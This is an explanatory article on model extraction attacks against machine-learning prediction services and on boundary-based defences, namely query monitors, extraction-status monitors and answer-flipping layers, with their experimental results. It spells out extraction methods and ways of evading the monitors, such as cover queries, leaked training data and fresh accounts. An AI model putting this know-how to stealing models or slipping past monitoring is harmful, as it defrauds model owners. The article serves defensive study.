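# False alarms and high-dimensional inputs in watermark-style and output-perturbation defences against model extraction

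## Model extraction and the decision boundary

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its answers. One family of defences works at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. Some of these defences count how many of a client's queries land near the boundary, while others falsify the answers there. Critics usually object that these defences raise many false alarms against honest users and fail when each input consists of many numbers, as an image does. Whether this is true depends largely on how the copying works, especially how often an attacker needs to query near the boundary.

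### The victim, the surrogate and the answers

Most of the research assumes a prediction service, in which a company trains a model, keeps it on a server and answers queries over the internet, typically for a fee per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) names Amazon, Google and Microsoft Azure as providers. The client sees inputs and outputs but not the model's parameters (the numbers set by training). The model behind the service is called the victim model. An attacker poses as a client, collects pairs of inputs and outputs, and uses them to train or reconstruct a second model, called the surrogate. Some papers call the victim the "target" or "oracle" and the surrogate the "substitute".

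In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sort the motives for model extraction into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the predictions without paying for them or for the training. An attacker doing reconnaissance uses a copy of the model to prepare another attack. For example, someone with a copy of a spam filter can test messages against it in private until one gets through, or search it for traces of the owner's training data.

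Services differ in how much they disclose in each answer. An image classifier might return only a hard label, such as "dog", or a probability for every class, such as 0.83 for dog, 0.12 for fox and 0.05 for cat. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) lists five levels of disclosure, from the hard label alone to the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. With two classes, a hard label gives the attacker one bit per query.

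Ways of scoring the copy also differ. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the usual starting point for this literature, uses two scores. Each is the share of a set of inputs on which victim and surrogate give the same label. The first uses test data, which resemble the data on which the owner trained the victim. The second uses random inputs, drawn uniformly from everything the model could accept (10,000 draws gave stable estimates). A random image of this kind looks like television static. Hardly any customer would send one, so a thief who wants to resell predictions can mostly ignore the second score.

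Neither score measures whether the surrogate's predictions are correct. Jagielski and colleagues use "accuracy" for agreement with the truth and "fidelity" for agreement with the victim, including its mistakes. A surrogate that corrects the victim's errors therefore loses fidelity. Functional equivalence is the extreme case, in which the two models agree on every possible input.

### Finding the boundary by halving

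Suppose a lender's model looks at two features of an applicant, income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves the loan when

income − 2 × debt − 7 > 0.

On a chart with income on one axis and debt on the other, the decision boundary is a straight line, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. An attacker who receives only hard labels does not know where the line is. He queries the model with an applicant who has a debt of 10 and an income of 60, and the model approves. It refuses an applicant with the same debt and an income of 20, so the boundary must pass between these two points.

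A line search finds the income at which the model's decision changes by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the model refuses an income of $20,000 and approves one of $60,000, the attacker first tries $40,000. The model approves it, so the threshold lies between $20,000 and $40,000. He then tries $30,000 (approved), $25,000 (refused) and $27,500 (approved), halving the interval each time. Ten halvings divide the initial $40,000 interval by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves about $39 around the true threshold of $27,000. Seven of the ten queries fall within $750 of that threshold.

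A few such crossings are enough to recover the whole rule. Starting from the approved applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, the attacker reaches the boundary by lowering income by 33 or by raising debt by 16.5. Debt therefore counts twice as heavily as income, in the opposite direction. Any one boundary point then fixes the constant. The overall scale of the weights stays unknown, but it does not affect the labels. With more features, the attacker runs one search per feature. Lowd and Meek published this attack in 2005 for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a single flat boundary.

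A more precise search gives the attacker a better copy, but it requires queries even closer to the boundary. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, a 2024 paper that runs the same binary search on neural networks, points out that stopping the search early leaves the point slightly off the boundary, and that this offset adds noise to the copied model. In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) conclude that a service can watch for queries close to the boundary, because locating it precisely takes an unusual number of them.

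### What Tramèr and colleagues extracted

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues ran their attacks against the live services of Amazon and BigML, a smaller company that let users charge one another for predictions. They trained the victim models in their own accounts and told the affected companies what they had found. In four highlighted cases, the surrogate matched the victim on every input they tested.

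| Service | Victim | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income data | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit data | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

An attacker can extract a logistic regression model by solving linear equations, without locating its decision boundary. The model computes a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where x is the input, w the list of feature weights and β a constant. Since ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, each returned value of p gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries on almost any random inputs are enough to solve for them exactly. In local tests on two-class models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most,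 which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The method also works on small neural networks, although their equations are nonlinear. With 11,125 queries to a network with 2,225 parameters, the extracted copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test data and 99.99% of random inputs.

Extracting a decision tree required a search. A tree applies a series of tests to the input (is the size above 40?) and ends in a leaf, which carries a label and a confidence score. The score often differs from leaf to leaf, so the attacker can use it to identify the leaf. The attacker varies one feature at a time, using binary search to find the values at which the score changes. This recovers every threshold in the tree, and the queries concentrate around those thresholds.

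Both methods use the numbers that accompany the label, so the obvious defence is to make those numbers less precise or withhold them. Rounding did little to protect logistic models. BigML already reported only five decimal places, and rounding to four or five had no effect on the attack against multi-class regression. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used labels alone. Rounding hurt the attack on classification trees more. Three or four places were enough to spoil it for most trees, but for two trees it worked just as well until the scores were rounded to two places.

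Withholding the probabilities altogether makes extraction take more queries. On two-class linear models, the Lowd and Meek attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as equation-solving. Tramèr and colleagues also tried retraining, in which the attacker labels a batch of inputs with the victim's answers and trains a surrogate on them. They compared three ways of choosing the inputs: at random, by line search towards the victim's boundary, and "adaptively", in rounds, by picking the points the current surrogate is least certain about.

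| Victim, hard labels only | Average queries | Agreement with victim | Did seeking the boundary help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear model | 827 | over 99% | Yes |
| Multi-class logistic regression | 26,000 | over 99.9% | Adaptive choice did, line search did not |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 2,050 | over 99% | Adaptive choice did best |
| Small neural network | 108,200 | 99.16% on test data, 98.24% on random inputs | Little |

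Hiding the probabilities therefore raised the number of queries needed to steal a model from a few dozen to hundreds or many thousands. This is a real gain for the owner, but it would not stop an attacker with enough at stake, such as someone trying to evade an intrusion detector. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) later found much the same for deeper networks. Labels suffice to train a surrogate that predicts well, and probabilities mainly help an attacker craft inputs that fool the victim model.

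The last column of the table matters for boundary defences because only some attacks crowd their queries near the boundary, and only against some models. Already in 2016, crowding brought little benefit against neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues used no line search when they attacked an image classifier trained on a billion proprietary images; they sent it ordinary pictures from a public collection. However, the multi-class surrogates of 2016 agreed with their victims more often on test data than on random inputs. Tramèr and colleagues infer that ordinary inputs sit, on average, far from the boundary, which would help a defender who watches the boundary. But their data had at most 105 features, so this is weak evidence about photographs.

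An attacker who wants the victim's actual parameters but receives only hard labels must still work with the decision boundary, because, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), a switch of label is the only change the attacker can observe. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attack follows the boundary from bend to bend and recovers the network layer by layer. They report extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier.

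It is not yet clear how well this works against a real service. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) objects that the demonstration on a trained network was done with access to the network's internals, and that an outsider's estimate of the boundary is so noisy that false bends are hard to tell from true ones. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argues that a single neuron that is almost always on can block the attack, and that observing it switch becomes exponentially harder with depth.

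### Input dimension

The input dimension, d, is the number of separate values in one input as the model receives it. For the lender, d was 2. The credit data behind BigML's tree has 11 columns, so d = 11. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has d = 150,528. Services often replace a column of categories with one yes-or-no column per category, which increases d.

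The attacker needs more queries as the input dimension grows, even for a linear model, which is the easiest case. At ten halvings per feature, the attack takes 110 queries for the credit table, 7,840 for the small grey image and about 1.5 million for the colour image.

### Two watermarks, two false positives

In this field, "watermark" refers to two kinds of defence that have almost nothing in common. Both descend from digital watermarking, in which the owner of an image hides a faint pattern in its pixels and a detector later checks for it. The detector classifies images as marked or unmarked, so it has a decision boundary, and pirates use line searches on it to find the smallest change that erases the mark. Designers of these detectors learned to monitor for suspicious runs of queries near the boundary. Quiring and colleagues adapted this monitoring to model extraction. Their defence is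 called a watermark-style detector only because of this origin, and it does not embed a mark in anything.

An ownership watermark is an unusual behaviour that the owner gives a model or its answers, such as an odd response to a secret set of inputs, in the hope that a surrogate will inherit it. If a suspicious model turns up later, the owner tests it for the same behaviour. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use "watermark" in the older sense of an ownership mark in images and text, which has a similar purpose but is embedded in the data.

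"False positive" also means different things for watermark-style detectors and ownership watermarks. A watermark-style detector raises a false alarm when it flags an honest client, one who wants the answers for their own sake, and the service may cut off a paying customer as a result. An ownership watermark produces a false ownership claim when its test wrongly identifies an independently trained model as a stolen copy, and the model's developer then faces an accusation of theft. When Juuti and colleagues report "no false positives" for their detector, they mean alarms on benign queries, so the result does not apply to ownership claims.

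A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Some experiments measure it per query, some per batch and some per client. A monitor that judges each query separately has ten thousand chances to raise a false alarm against a customer who sends ten thousand queries.

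## Counting queries near the boundary

Designers of image watermarks had to defend a decision boundary some twenty years before prediction services did. In a simple scheme, the owner of a grey image of 128 by 128 pixels makes every pixel two steps brighter or two steps darker, following a secret random pattern w. The detector multiplies each pixel of an image x by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and reports a mark if the total exceeds a threshold η:

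x·w > η.

In an unmarked image, the positive and negative products roughly cancel. In a marked image, the pattern multiplied by itself adds 2 × 2 = 4 for every pixel, or 65,536 in all, which lifts the sum over the threshold. Such a detector is a linear classifier with 16,384 features, and its weights are the secret pattern.

### Erasing a mark by querying the detector

To remove the mark, a pirate needs access to the detector but not to the pattern. *Forgotten Siblings*, the 2018 version of Quiring, Arp and Rieck's *Fraternal Twins*, gives two examples of such access: a website that verifies images and a media player that enforces copy protection. The pirate searches for the smallest change that erases the mark, which watermarking researchers call an oracle attack.

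Quiring (2021) describes one such attack, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, in *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space*. The pirate first lowers the contrast of the marked image until the detector stops reporting the mark, which puts him at the boundary. He then changes one pixel slightly, runs a line search back to the boundary and records how far the new boundary point is from the original image. He repeats this for every pixel to find the direction in which that distance shrinks fastest, then moves that way and starts again. If the boundary is flat, one round is enough. With ten halvings in each pixel's line search, a round on the 128-by-128 image takes about 164,000 queries, nearly all of them close to the boundary.

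A more ambitious pirate recovers the pattern itself, which also lets him add the owner's mark to other images. In the simple scheme, the boundary is perpendicular to w, so finding the boundary's orientation reveals the pattern up to scale. Quiring and colleagues treat this as the counterpart of model extraction. For a linear detector, the task is much the same as in Lowd and Meek's attack on a linear classifier.

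### From random answers to a record of queries

One early defence answered at random whenever an image fell within a band around the boundary. A single wrong answer can make a line search continue in the wrong half of its interval.

The band does not stop an attack that Kalker published in 1998, because that attack needs no exact boundary point. The pirate starts anywhere near the boundary and adds random patterns u₁, u₂ and so on, whose entries are all +k or −k. If the detector reports a mark, he keeps the pattern as it is, and otherwise he reverses its signs. The sum of the results estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary:

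m = Σ νᵢuᵢ, where νᵢ is +1 for "marked" and −1 for "unmarked".

All the patterns have the same length, so the test images lie at a fixed distance from the starting point. Quiring explains that most of them can land outside the band, where the detector's answers are correct. In 2009, El Choubassi and Moulin found another way to get around the randomisation. Even a randomised detector has a "p-boundary", the set of images on which it reports a mark with some fixed probability p, and the pirate can use this in place of the true boundary.

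Other designers gave the boundary a more intricate shape, such as a fractal, or added small indentations ("snake traps") to catch attackers who wander along it at random. An attacker can get past a fractal by following its outer envelope. Quiring concludes that such measures make an attack harder without preventing it, and that watermarking researchers therefore turned to monitors that record queries.

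Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2014), in *Are you threatening me?*, proposed two such monitors. One assumes very little about the attacker's behaviour, and the other assumes that the attack follows a well-defined path. They report that either monitor needs only a few observations. Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues (2015), in *On the effectiveness of meta-detection for countering oracle attacks in watermarking*, describe the simple monitor as based on how close the queries come to the detection boundary, and concede that the 2014 analysis made a limiting assumption about the queries the monitor receives. In *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (2017), the same group assumes that the attacker knows about the monitor and studies the contest when both sides play as well as they can.

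Quiring and colleagues write the general design as a second function running beside the classifier. For the current input xₜ, the service returns

Ψ( f(xₜ), m(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₗ) ).

The function f is the ordinary classifier, and m examines the latest query together with the l queries before it. Ψ returns the classifier's answer unless m detects an attack, and then it blocks or misleads the client. An honest client therefore gets correct answers even near the boundary until m raises an alarm, whereas a randomised band gives wrong answers to anyone who queries near the boundary.

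A detector can also judge each query on its own. Quiring and colleagues built a watermark detector that answers at random when an image is too far from any ordinary edit of the marked picture, such as compression, added noise or a change of brightness. The Blind Newton attack erased the mark from all 50 test images without this check, but from only 6% of them at the two loosest of the check's seven settings and from none at the other five. Two of those five settings flagged no harmless edits as suspicious, while the strictest flagged 4.47%. The test edits were new but of the same kinds as those used to train the detector, and Quiring and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 preprint that other kinds of distortion may cause false alarms.

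### Margins around the leaves of a tree

Quiring and colleagues applied the idea to model extraction, using decision trees and the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. A tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf. The queries from the attacker's line searches cluster along the sides of these boxes, which are the tree's thresholds.

The monitor puts a margin around each of these thresholds, with a width that depends on the training data. Suppose one leaf of a lender's tree covers incomes from $27,000 to $60,000. The service uses kernel density estimation, which smooths individual data points into a curve, to estimate how common each income is among the training applicants in that leaf. The margin starts at the $27,000 threshold and covers incomes rarer than a chosen level, perhaps up to $29,000. The service repeats this for every feature and every leaf. Margins are narrower where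 more training applicants are close to the threshold.

According to the preprint, this construction lets the service control how often an honest query falls inside a margin, but this holds only while honest clients send inputs that resemble the training data. The construction also gives the weakest protection to the thresholds near which most honest applicants lie, because the margins there are narrow and a line search enters a narrow margin only in its last few steps.

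The monitor then computes a ratio for each leaf from the queries inside and outside its margin, and raises the alarm if the average ratio over all leaves is above 0.3. In the preprint, the ratio is the number of queries inside the margin divided by all queries to the leaf, but in the published paper it is the number inside divided by the number outside. If three queries in ten fall inside, the first definition gives 0.30 and the second 0.43. The experimental figures are the same in both versions, so presumably only one of the definitions was used to produce them.

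For a line search, the difference between the two definitions hardly matters. In the loan example from the previous section, seven of the ten queries fell within $750 of the true threshold. If the margin extended $750 on each side, the ratio would be 0.7 by one definition (seven of ten) and 2.3 by the other (seven to three).

Averaging over leaves makes an attack harder to hide. A client cannot lower the average much by repeating one harmless input, because that input always lands in the same leaf. The client has to dilute the ratio in nearly every leaf, including leaves they have not yet found.

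After an alarm, the service either blocks the client or returns random answers. Random answers are arguably worse for an honest client that the monitor flagged by mistake, because the client may keep paying for them and using them, whereas a blocked client can complain.

### How much of the tree the attacker recovered

Quiring and colleagues tested the monitor on five small public datasets. They trained the tree and set the margins on half of each dataset and used the other half to simulate an honest client. They ran the attack with code published by Tramèr and colleagues, and repeated every experiment five times. According to the preprint, they chose the alarm threshold of 0.3 beforehand by cross-validation, which tests a setting on parts of the data held back from training.

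| Dataset | Samples | Features | Leaves (average) | Queries to copy the undefended tree | Queries before the block | Leaves extracted before the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 400 | 8 | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 777 | 17 | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 1,070 | 11 | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 1,599 | 11 | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

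Without the monitor, the attacker recovered every leaf of every tree. When the service answered at random after the alarm, he recovered no more leaves than when it blocked him. The random answers led his line searches to keep finding thresholds that did not exist, and Quiring and colleagues stopped each attack after a million queries.

They describe the block as coming at the very beginning of the attack, but by then the attacker may have copied up to a fifth of the leaves. The attacker might also be able to return under another name. If each new account started where the last one stopped and got as far as the first before being blocked, five to eleven accounts would be enough to copy the tree. The experiments did not cover this case.

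Quiring and colleagues tested an attacker who adds cover queries solely to lower the ratio. They first used random values within each feature's range, with 40 cover queries for every real query. They then gave the attacker part of the training data to use as cover. The table shows the share of leaves the attacker extracted with 40 cover queries per real query.

| Dataset | Random cover | 10% of training data known | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
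|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100% | 76% | 91% | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Carseats | 46% | 50% | 87% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| College | 8% | 29% | 64% | 85% | 94% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 48% | 46% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 11% | 43% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random cover queries, the attacker extracted the whole tree on Iris, despite the published paper's claim that it still could not be extracted. (The preprint limits the claim to the larger datasets.) Random cover roughly doubled the attacker's yield on Carseats and Orange Juice but did not help on College or Wine Quality. On Wine Quality, the alarm came after 37,406 queries. About one in 41 was a real attack query, so the attacker made about 912 real queries, slightly fewer than the 978 made without cover. Quiring and colleagues explain that the attacker does not know where the training data lie and so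 cannot tell which inputs fall safely outside the margins.

Leaked training data solve this problem for the attacker, because they fall where honest queries fall. With 20% of the data, he extracted about nine-tenths of the leaves on four of the five datasets. For Wine Quality, 20% is about 160 wines. On Iris, 10% of the training data worked less well than random values, perhaps because 10% is only seven or eight flowers, which may not reach every leaf.

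The amount of cover matters as much as its quality. With one cover query per real query, the attacker never extracted more than 30% of the leaves, even when he held half the training data. This is because half of all queries are still inside a margin if every real query falls inside and every cover query outside. He needs at least three cover queries per real query to bring that share below 0.3, or four if the monitor uses the inside-to-outside ratio. With five cover queries and half the training data, he extracted between 89% and 100% of the leaves on four datasets, but only 32% on College.

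College has the most features of the five datasets, but one dataset is not enough to tell whether extra features make hiding harder.

Sending 40 cover queries with each real query multiplies the attacker's total by 41. Copying the Wine Quality tree this way would take about 394,000 queries instead of 9,615. If the service charges by the query, the monitor therefore makes extraction much more expensive. An attacker who already has half the training data may find it cheaper to train their own tree.

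### What the honest-client test measured

To test for false alarms, Quiring and colleagues sent the unused half of each dataset through the monitor as if it came from one honest client. The final ratio stayed at or below 0.2 on every dataset, under the alarm threshold of 0.3. The experiment found no false alarms, although later critics say detectors of this kind raise them often.

However, the test was easy because the honest queries came from the same dataset as the training data, and the margins cover the regions where those data are rare. A lender might train a model on applicants from one city and then win a client in another, where incomes cluster around different values. Many of that client's queries could fall inside the margins even though nobody is searching for the boundary.

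The test was also small, with at most 25 simulated clients (five datasets with five repetitions each). If the true false-alarm rate were 11% of clients, 25 independent runs would still produce no alarms about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95% standard the result cannot exclude a rate that high. The runs were also not independent, because the repetitions reused the same five datasets. The test covered only clients who sent between 75 queries (half of Iris) and about 800 (half of Wine Quality), and the rate could differ for clients who send fewer or many more.

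The 0.2 figure is the ratio at the end of each sequence. A monitor that checks after every query may compute higher values early on, when a leaf has received only one or two queries and a single query inside the margin dominates its ratio. The papers do not report the highest value reached during a sequence. A service could avoid these early false alarms by waiting for a minimum number of queries before it raises any alarm, but every attacker could then send that many queries undetected.

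The experiments tested only an attacker who must work near the boundary. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the victim's answers to ordinary inputs doesn't need to query there, and those queries may look just like an honest client's. *Forgotten Siblings* itself includes an attack of this type on a watermarking scheme called Broken Arrows. Quiring and colleagues trained a neural network on 40,000 images, half of them marked, until it could tell marked images from unmarked ones. They then used the network instead of the real detector to work out how to alter 250 marked images, and the detector no longer found the mark in any of them. Most of the search for the boundary took place on the attacker's own computer, where a monitor could not count the queries.

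Quiring and colleagues expect the margin defence to work for other classifiers, such as support vector machines, but tested it only on decision trees. The service can check each feature against a tree's list of thresholds, but a neural network has no such list.

### Measuring what a client has learned

A monitor can also ignore the boundary and estimate how good a copy the client could build from the answers received so far. In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017; MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service), Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues propose two ways to do this for decision trees. Both compute an "extraction status", a percentage that rises as the client learns more, and warn the owner when it passes a threshold the owner has set.

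Their first monitor plays the part of the attacker. It trains a tree of its own on each client's queries and the answers to them, and then tests how well that tree sorts a validation set, a collection of labelled examples supplied by the owner. The measure is information gain, the amount by which the tree reduces uncertainty about the labels. The uncertainty of a set S is its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of examples in class i. The tree T splits S into subsets S₁, S₂ and so on, one for each leaf, and its information gain is

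IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) × Entropy(Sₗ).

The extraction status is the gain of the client's tree divided by the gain of the owner's tree, times 100.

Suppose the validation set holds 50 approved and 50 refused loans, so its entropy is 1 bit. The tree built from a client's queries splits it into two leaves of 50, each with 45 loans of one kind and 5 of the other. The entropy within each leaf is 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. The owner's tree separates the loans better, with 49 of one kind and 1 of the other in each leaf, for a gain of 0.86 bits. The client's extraction status is 0.53/0.86, or about 62%.

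The second monitor measures how much of the input space the client has covered. For each leaf, it stores the lowest and highest value of each feature among the client's queries in that leaf. These ranges form a box whose volume is the product of its side lengths. The monitor adds up the volumes for each class, divides by the total volume of that class in the owner's tree, and averages the results, weighting each class by its share of the training data. For example, if a leaf covers incomes from 0 to 40 and debts from 0 to 20, queries spanning incomes from 10 to 30 and debts from 5 to 15 cover 200 of 800 units, or a quarter of the leaf.

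This takes far less storage and computing than keeping every query and retraining a tree, but the monitor has to know which leaf each query reached. Kesarwani and colleagues left out categorical features such as occupation because volume has no meaning for them. They do not discuss a loophole in the formula. If all of a client's queries share the same value of one feature, every box has a side of length zero and the client's status stays at zero. An attacker who guessed that some feature hardly affected the predictions could hold it constant and copy the rest of the tree without causing a warning.

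Unlike the margin monitor, both methods can pool the queries of several clients to catch an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts. Checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical, since 1,000 clients can form more than eight trillion groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which starts with the client with the highest status and repeatedly adds the client who raises the joint status most. For groups of five among 1,000 clients, this takes 4,990 evaluations, but it may miss the group with the highest joint status.

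Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitors on four decision trees hosted by BigML, trained on tax records, a social survey, email data and a survey on steak, with between 7 and 37 input features. Simulated attackers sent either random queries or the line searches of Tramèr and colleagues. The researchers then compared the extraction status with how often the attacker's copy agreed with the victim on test data. Coverage tracked this agreement more closely than information gain did. Information gain was too high early in the line-search attack, because that attack recovers one leaf at a time and makes no other use of its queries, while the monitor's tree learns from all of them. In one test of collusion, ten attackers each sent 1,000 line-search queries to the social-survey tree. The coverage status was 28% for a single attacker, 51% for three together and 69% for five.

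These tests included no honest clients, so they give no false-alarm rate. Given enough traffic, the information-gain monitor would probably flag many honest clients, because ordinary inputs are useful for training a tree. A hospital that sends thousands of real patient records to a diagnostic model would reach a high status without intending to copy the model. It would have the information to do so, but a warning that it was copying the model would be false. Kesarwani and colleagues suggest that owners could also use the status to set prices, where a client's intentions matter less.

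Both monitors compare the client's knowledge with the leaves of the owner's tree. Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks to future work. They planned to have the monitor train a simpler stand-in for the victim model and measure extraction against the stand-in.

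## Falsifying answers near the boundary

The monitors described so far must keep a record of each client and decide who is attacking. In *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) doubt that this works against attackers who collude, because the service would have to judge the queries of all its clients together. They expect this to cause so many false alarms that the service would shut itself down, but they offer no measurements to support the claim.

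Their alternative, a boundary differentially private layer (BDPL), treats every client alike. It passes most of the model's answers to the client unchanged but flips some of those for inputs close to the decision boundary. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and every input closer to the boundary than Δ belongs to the boundary zone. The 2019 version covers two-class classifiers that return only a hard label.

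The design assumes that an attacker needs queries in the zone and that honest clients rarely send them. Attacks that train a surrogate on ordinary inputs cast doubt on the first assumption. The experiments on the layer provide evidence about both.

### Testing a query's neighbours

A neural network has no list of thresholds to check, so the layer has to test whether a query lies in the zone. It raises and lowers one feature at a time by Δ and runs the model on each altered input, which gives 2d neighbours for a query with d features. If the model labels any neighbour differently from the query, the boundary must lie between them, and the layer treats the query as sensitive.

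The lender's rule from the first section approves a loan when income − 2 × debt − 7 > 0. An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 10 scores 1, so the model approves. If Δ is 2, one neighbour of this query has an income of 26 and a score of −1. The model refuses that neighbour, so the query is in the zone. An applicant with the same debt and an income of 60 scores 33. The four neighbours' scores differ from that by at most 4, so the layer leaves the answer unchanged.

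Zheng and colleagues prove that the test is exact if the boundary is flat near the query and distance means Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all features. The inputs within Δ of the query then form a diamond whose corners are the 2d neighbours. A flat boundary cannot cut into the diamond without separating at least one corner from the centre. Under straight-line distance, those inputs form a ball that extends beyond the diamond, so the test can miss queries that lie within Δ of the boundary. Both the misses and the number of model runs grow with d, which matters for images because they have many features.

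### How many answers to flip

For a sensitive query, the layer returns the model's predicted label with probability p and the other label with probability 1 − p. Statisticians call this randomised response. Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on delicate subjects. Because each reply is partly random, a "yes" proves little about the person who gave it.

A privacy parameter ε fixes p. Suppose an attacker sends two queries from the zone, with true labels y₁ and y₂, and receives the answers A₁ and A₂. He wants to know whether the true labels differ, because the boundary would then run between the two points. The layer satisfies "ε-boundary differential privacy" if, for every such pair,

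e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[y₁ = y₂ | A₁, A₂] / Pr[y₁ ≠ y₂ | A₁, A₂] ≤ e^ε.

When ε is 0, the answers give no information about whether the labels match. When ε is 0.01, they can shift even odds to at most 1.01 to 1, and when ε is 0.64, to at most about 1.9 to 1.

The value of p follows from the case in which the two answers agree. If the true labels also agree, the layer must have told the truth twice or flipped twice, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². If the true labels differ, it must have flipped exactly one of them, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Setting the ratio of these two equal to e^ε and solving for p gives

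p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε).

The strictest setting that Zheng and colleagues tested was ε = 0.01. The square root is then 0.142 and the denominator 4.02, so p is about 0.535 and the layer flips 46.5% of the answers in the zone, which is close to tossing a coin. At the most lenient setting, ε = 0.64, p is about 0.778 and the layer still flips 22%.

The derivation treats matching and differing labels as equally likely before the attacker sees any answer. But two nearly identical inputs almost always have the same label, and an attacker knows this.

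An attacker could get around random noise by sending the same input a thousand times and taking the majority answer. To prevent this, the layer stores each query it has treated as sensitive, along with the answer it gave, and returns that answer whenever the same query is repeated. It does not need to store queries outside the zone because their answers never vary. The cache also prevents honest clients from discovering a false answer by asking again.

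### What the attacker lost

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two public datasets. Mushrooms has 8,124 records and 113 attributes, and its label indicates whether a mushroom is poisonous. Adult has 48,842 census records and 109 attributes, and its label indicates whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They scaled every attribute to between −1 and 1 and trained a logistic regression and a neural network with 20 hidden neurons on each dataset. The attacker knew the type of model and used line searches, with up to 20,000 queries.

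With Δ at 1/8 and ε at 0.01, the layer lowered the surrogate's agreement with the victim by up to 12 percentage points. It had little effect on attacks of fewer than 5,000 queries. These figures are for inputs inside the zone, where the defence should work best.

The width of the zone mattered more than the amount of noise. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 cut agreement by up to 12 points for logistic regression and up to 10 for the neural networks. Lowering ε from 0.64 to 0.01, which doubles the share of flipped answers in the zone, cut agreement by at most 4 points. For the neural networks, a zone of 1/32 was hardly better than one of 1/64.

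Zheng and colleagues also compared the layer with a service that flips answers at random everywhere, tuning the random flips until both defences gave the same overall agreement on the Mushrooms logistic regression. They do not report how many answers each defence falsified to reach that agreement. Inside the zone, agreement was 5 to 7 points lower with the layer than with random flips. This confirms that the layer concentrates the damage near the boundary, where it would affect someone planning to evade the model. A thief who only wants to resell predictions cares about overall agreement, which the comparison held equal.

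### What honest clients lose

"Utility" in these experiments is the share of answers that the layer did not flip. With Δ at 1/8 and ε at 0.01, utility stayed above 80% in every case except logistic regression on the Adult dataset. Zheng and colleagues consider this a moderate loss.

The utility figure also reveals how many queries were in the zone. The layer flips answers only there, so

share of false answers = share of queries in the zone × (1 − p).

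At a utility of 80%, 20% of the answers are false. The layer flips 46.5% of the answers in the zone, so about 43% of the measured queries (0.20/0.465) must have been in the zone. At a utility of 90%, the share would be about 22%. For Adult with logistic regression, the share must have been more than 43%.

A crowded zone is a problem if the queries came from honest clients, but it is expected if they came from the attacker's line searches. The 2019 paper defines utility over the "queries issued by clients", which could mean either. The later journal version, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues), states that utility was measured on the test data, which are ordinary records of the kind an honest client would send. On this account, as many as four in ten ordinary queries fell in a zone that normal users were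 supposed to avoid.

Some details fit this account poorly. Both papers plot utility against the number of queries, up to 20,000, although Mushrooms has only 8,124 records. The journal version also converts an 11% loss of utility into about 1,500 of an attack's 15,000 queries, as if the false answers had gone to the attacker. If the curves do follow the attacker's queries, nobody has measured how much utility honest clients lose. The explicit statement about test data is still the best evidence available.

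If we take this at face value, an honest client who sends 1,000 records at a utility of 80% receives 430 answers from inside the zone. About 200 of these are false and 230 are true, and the client can't tell which are which. When the model correctly classifies a mushroom in the zone as poisonous, the service answers "edible" 46% of the time.

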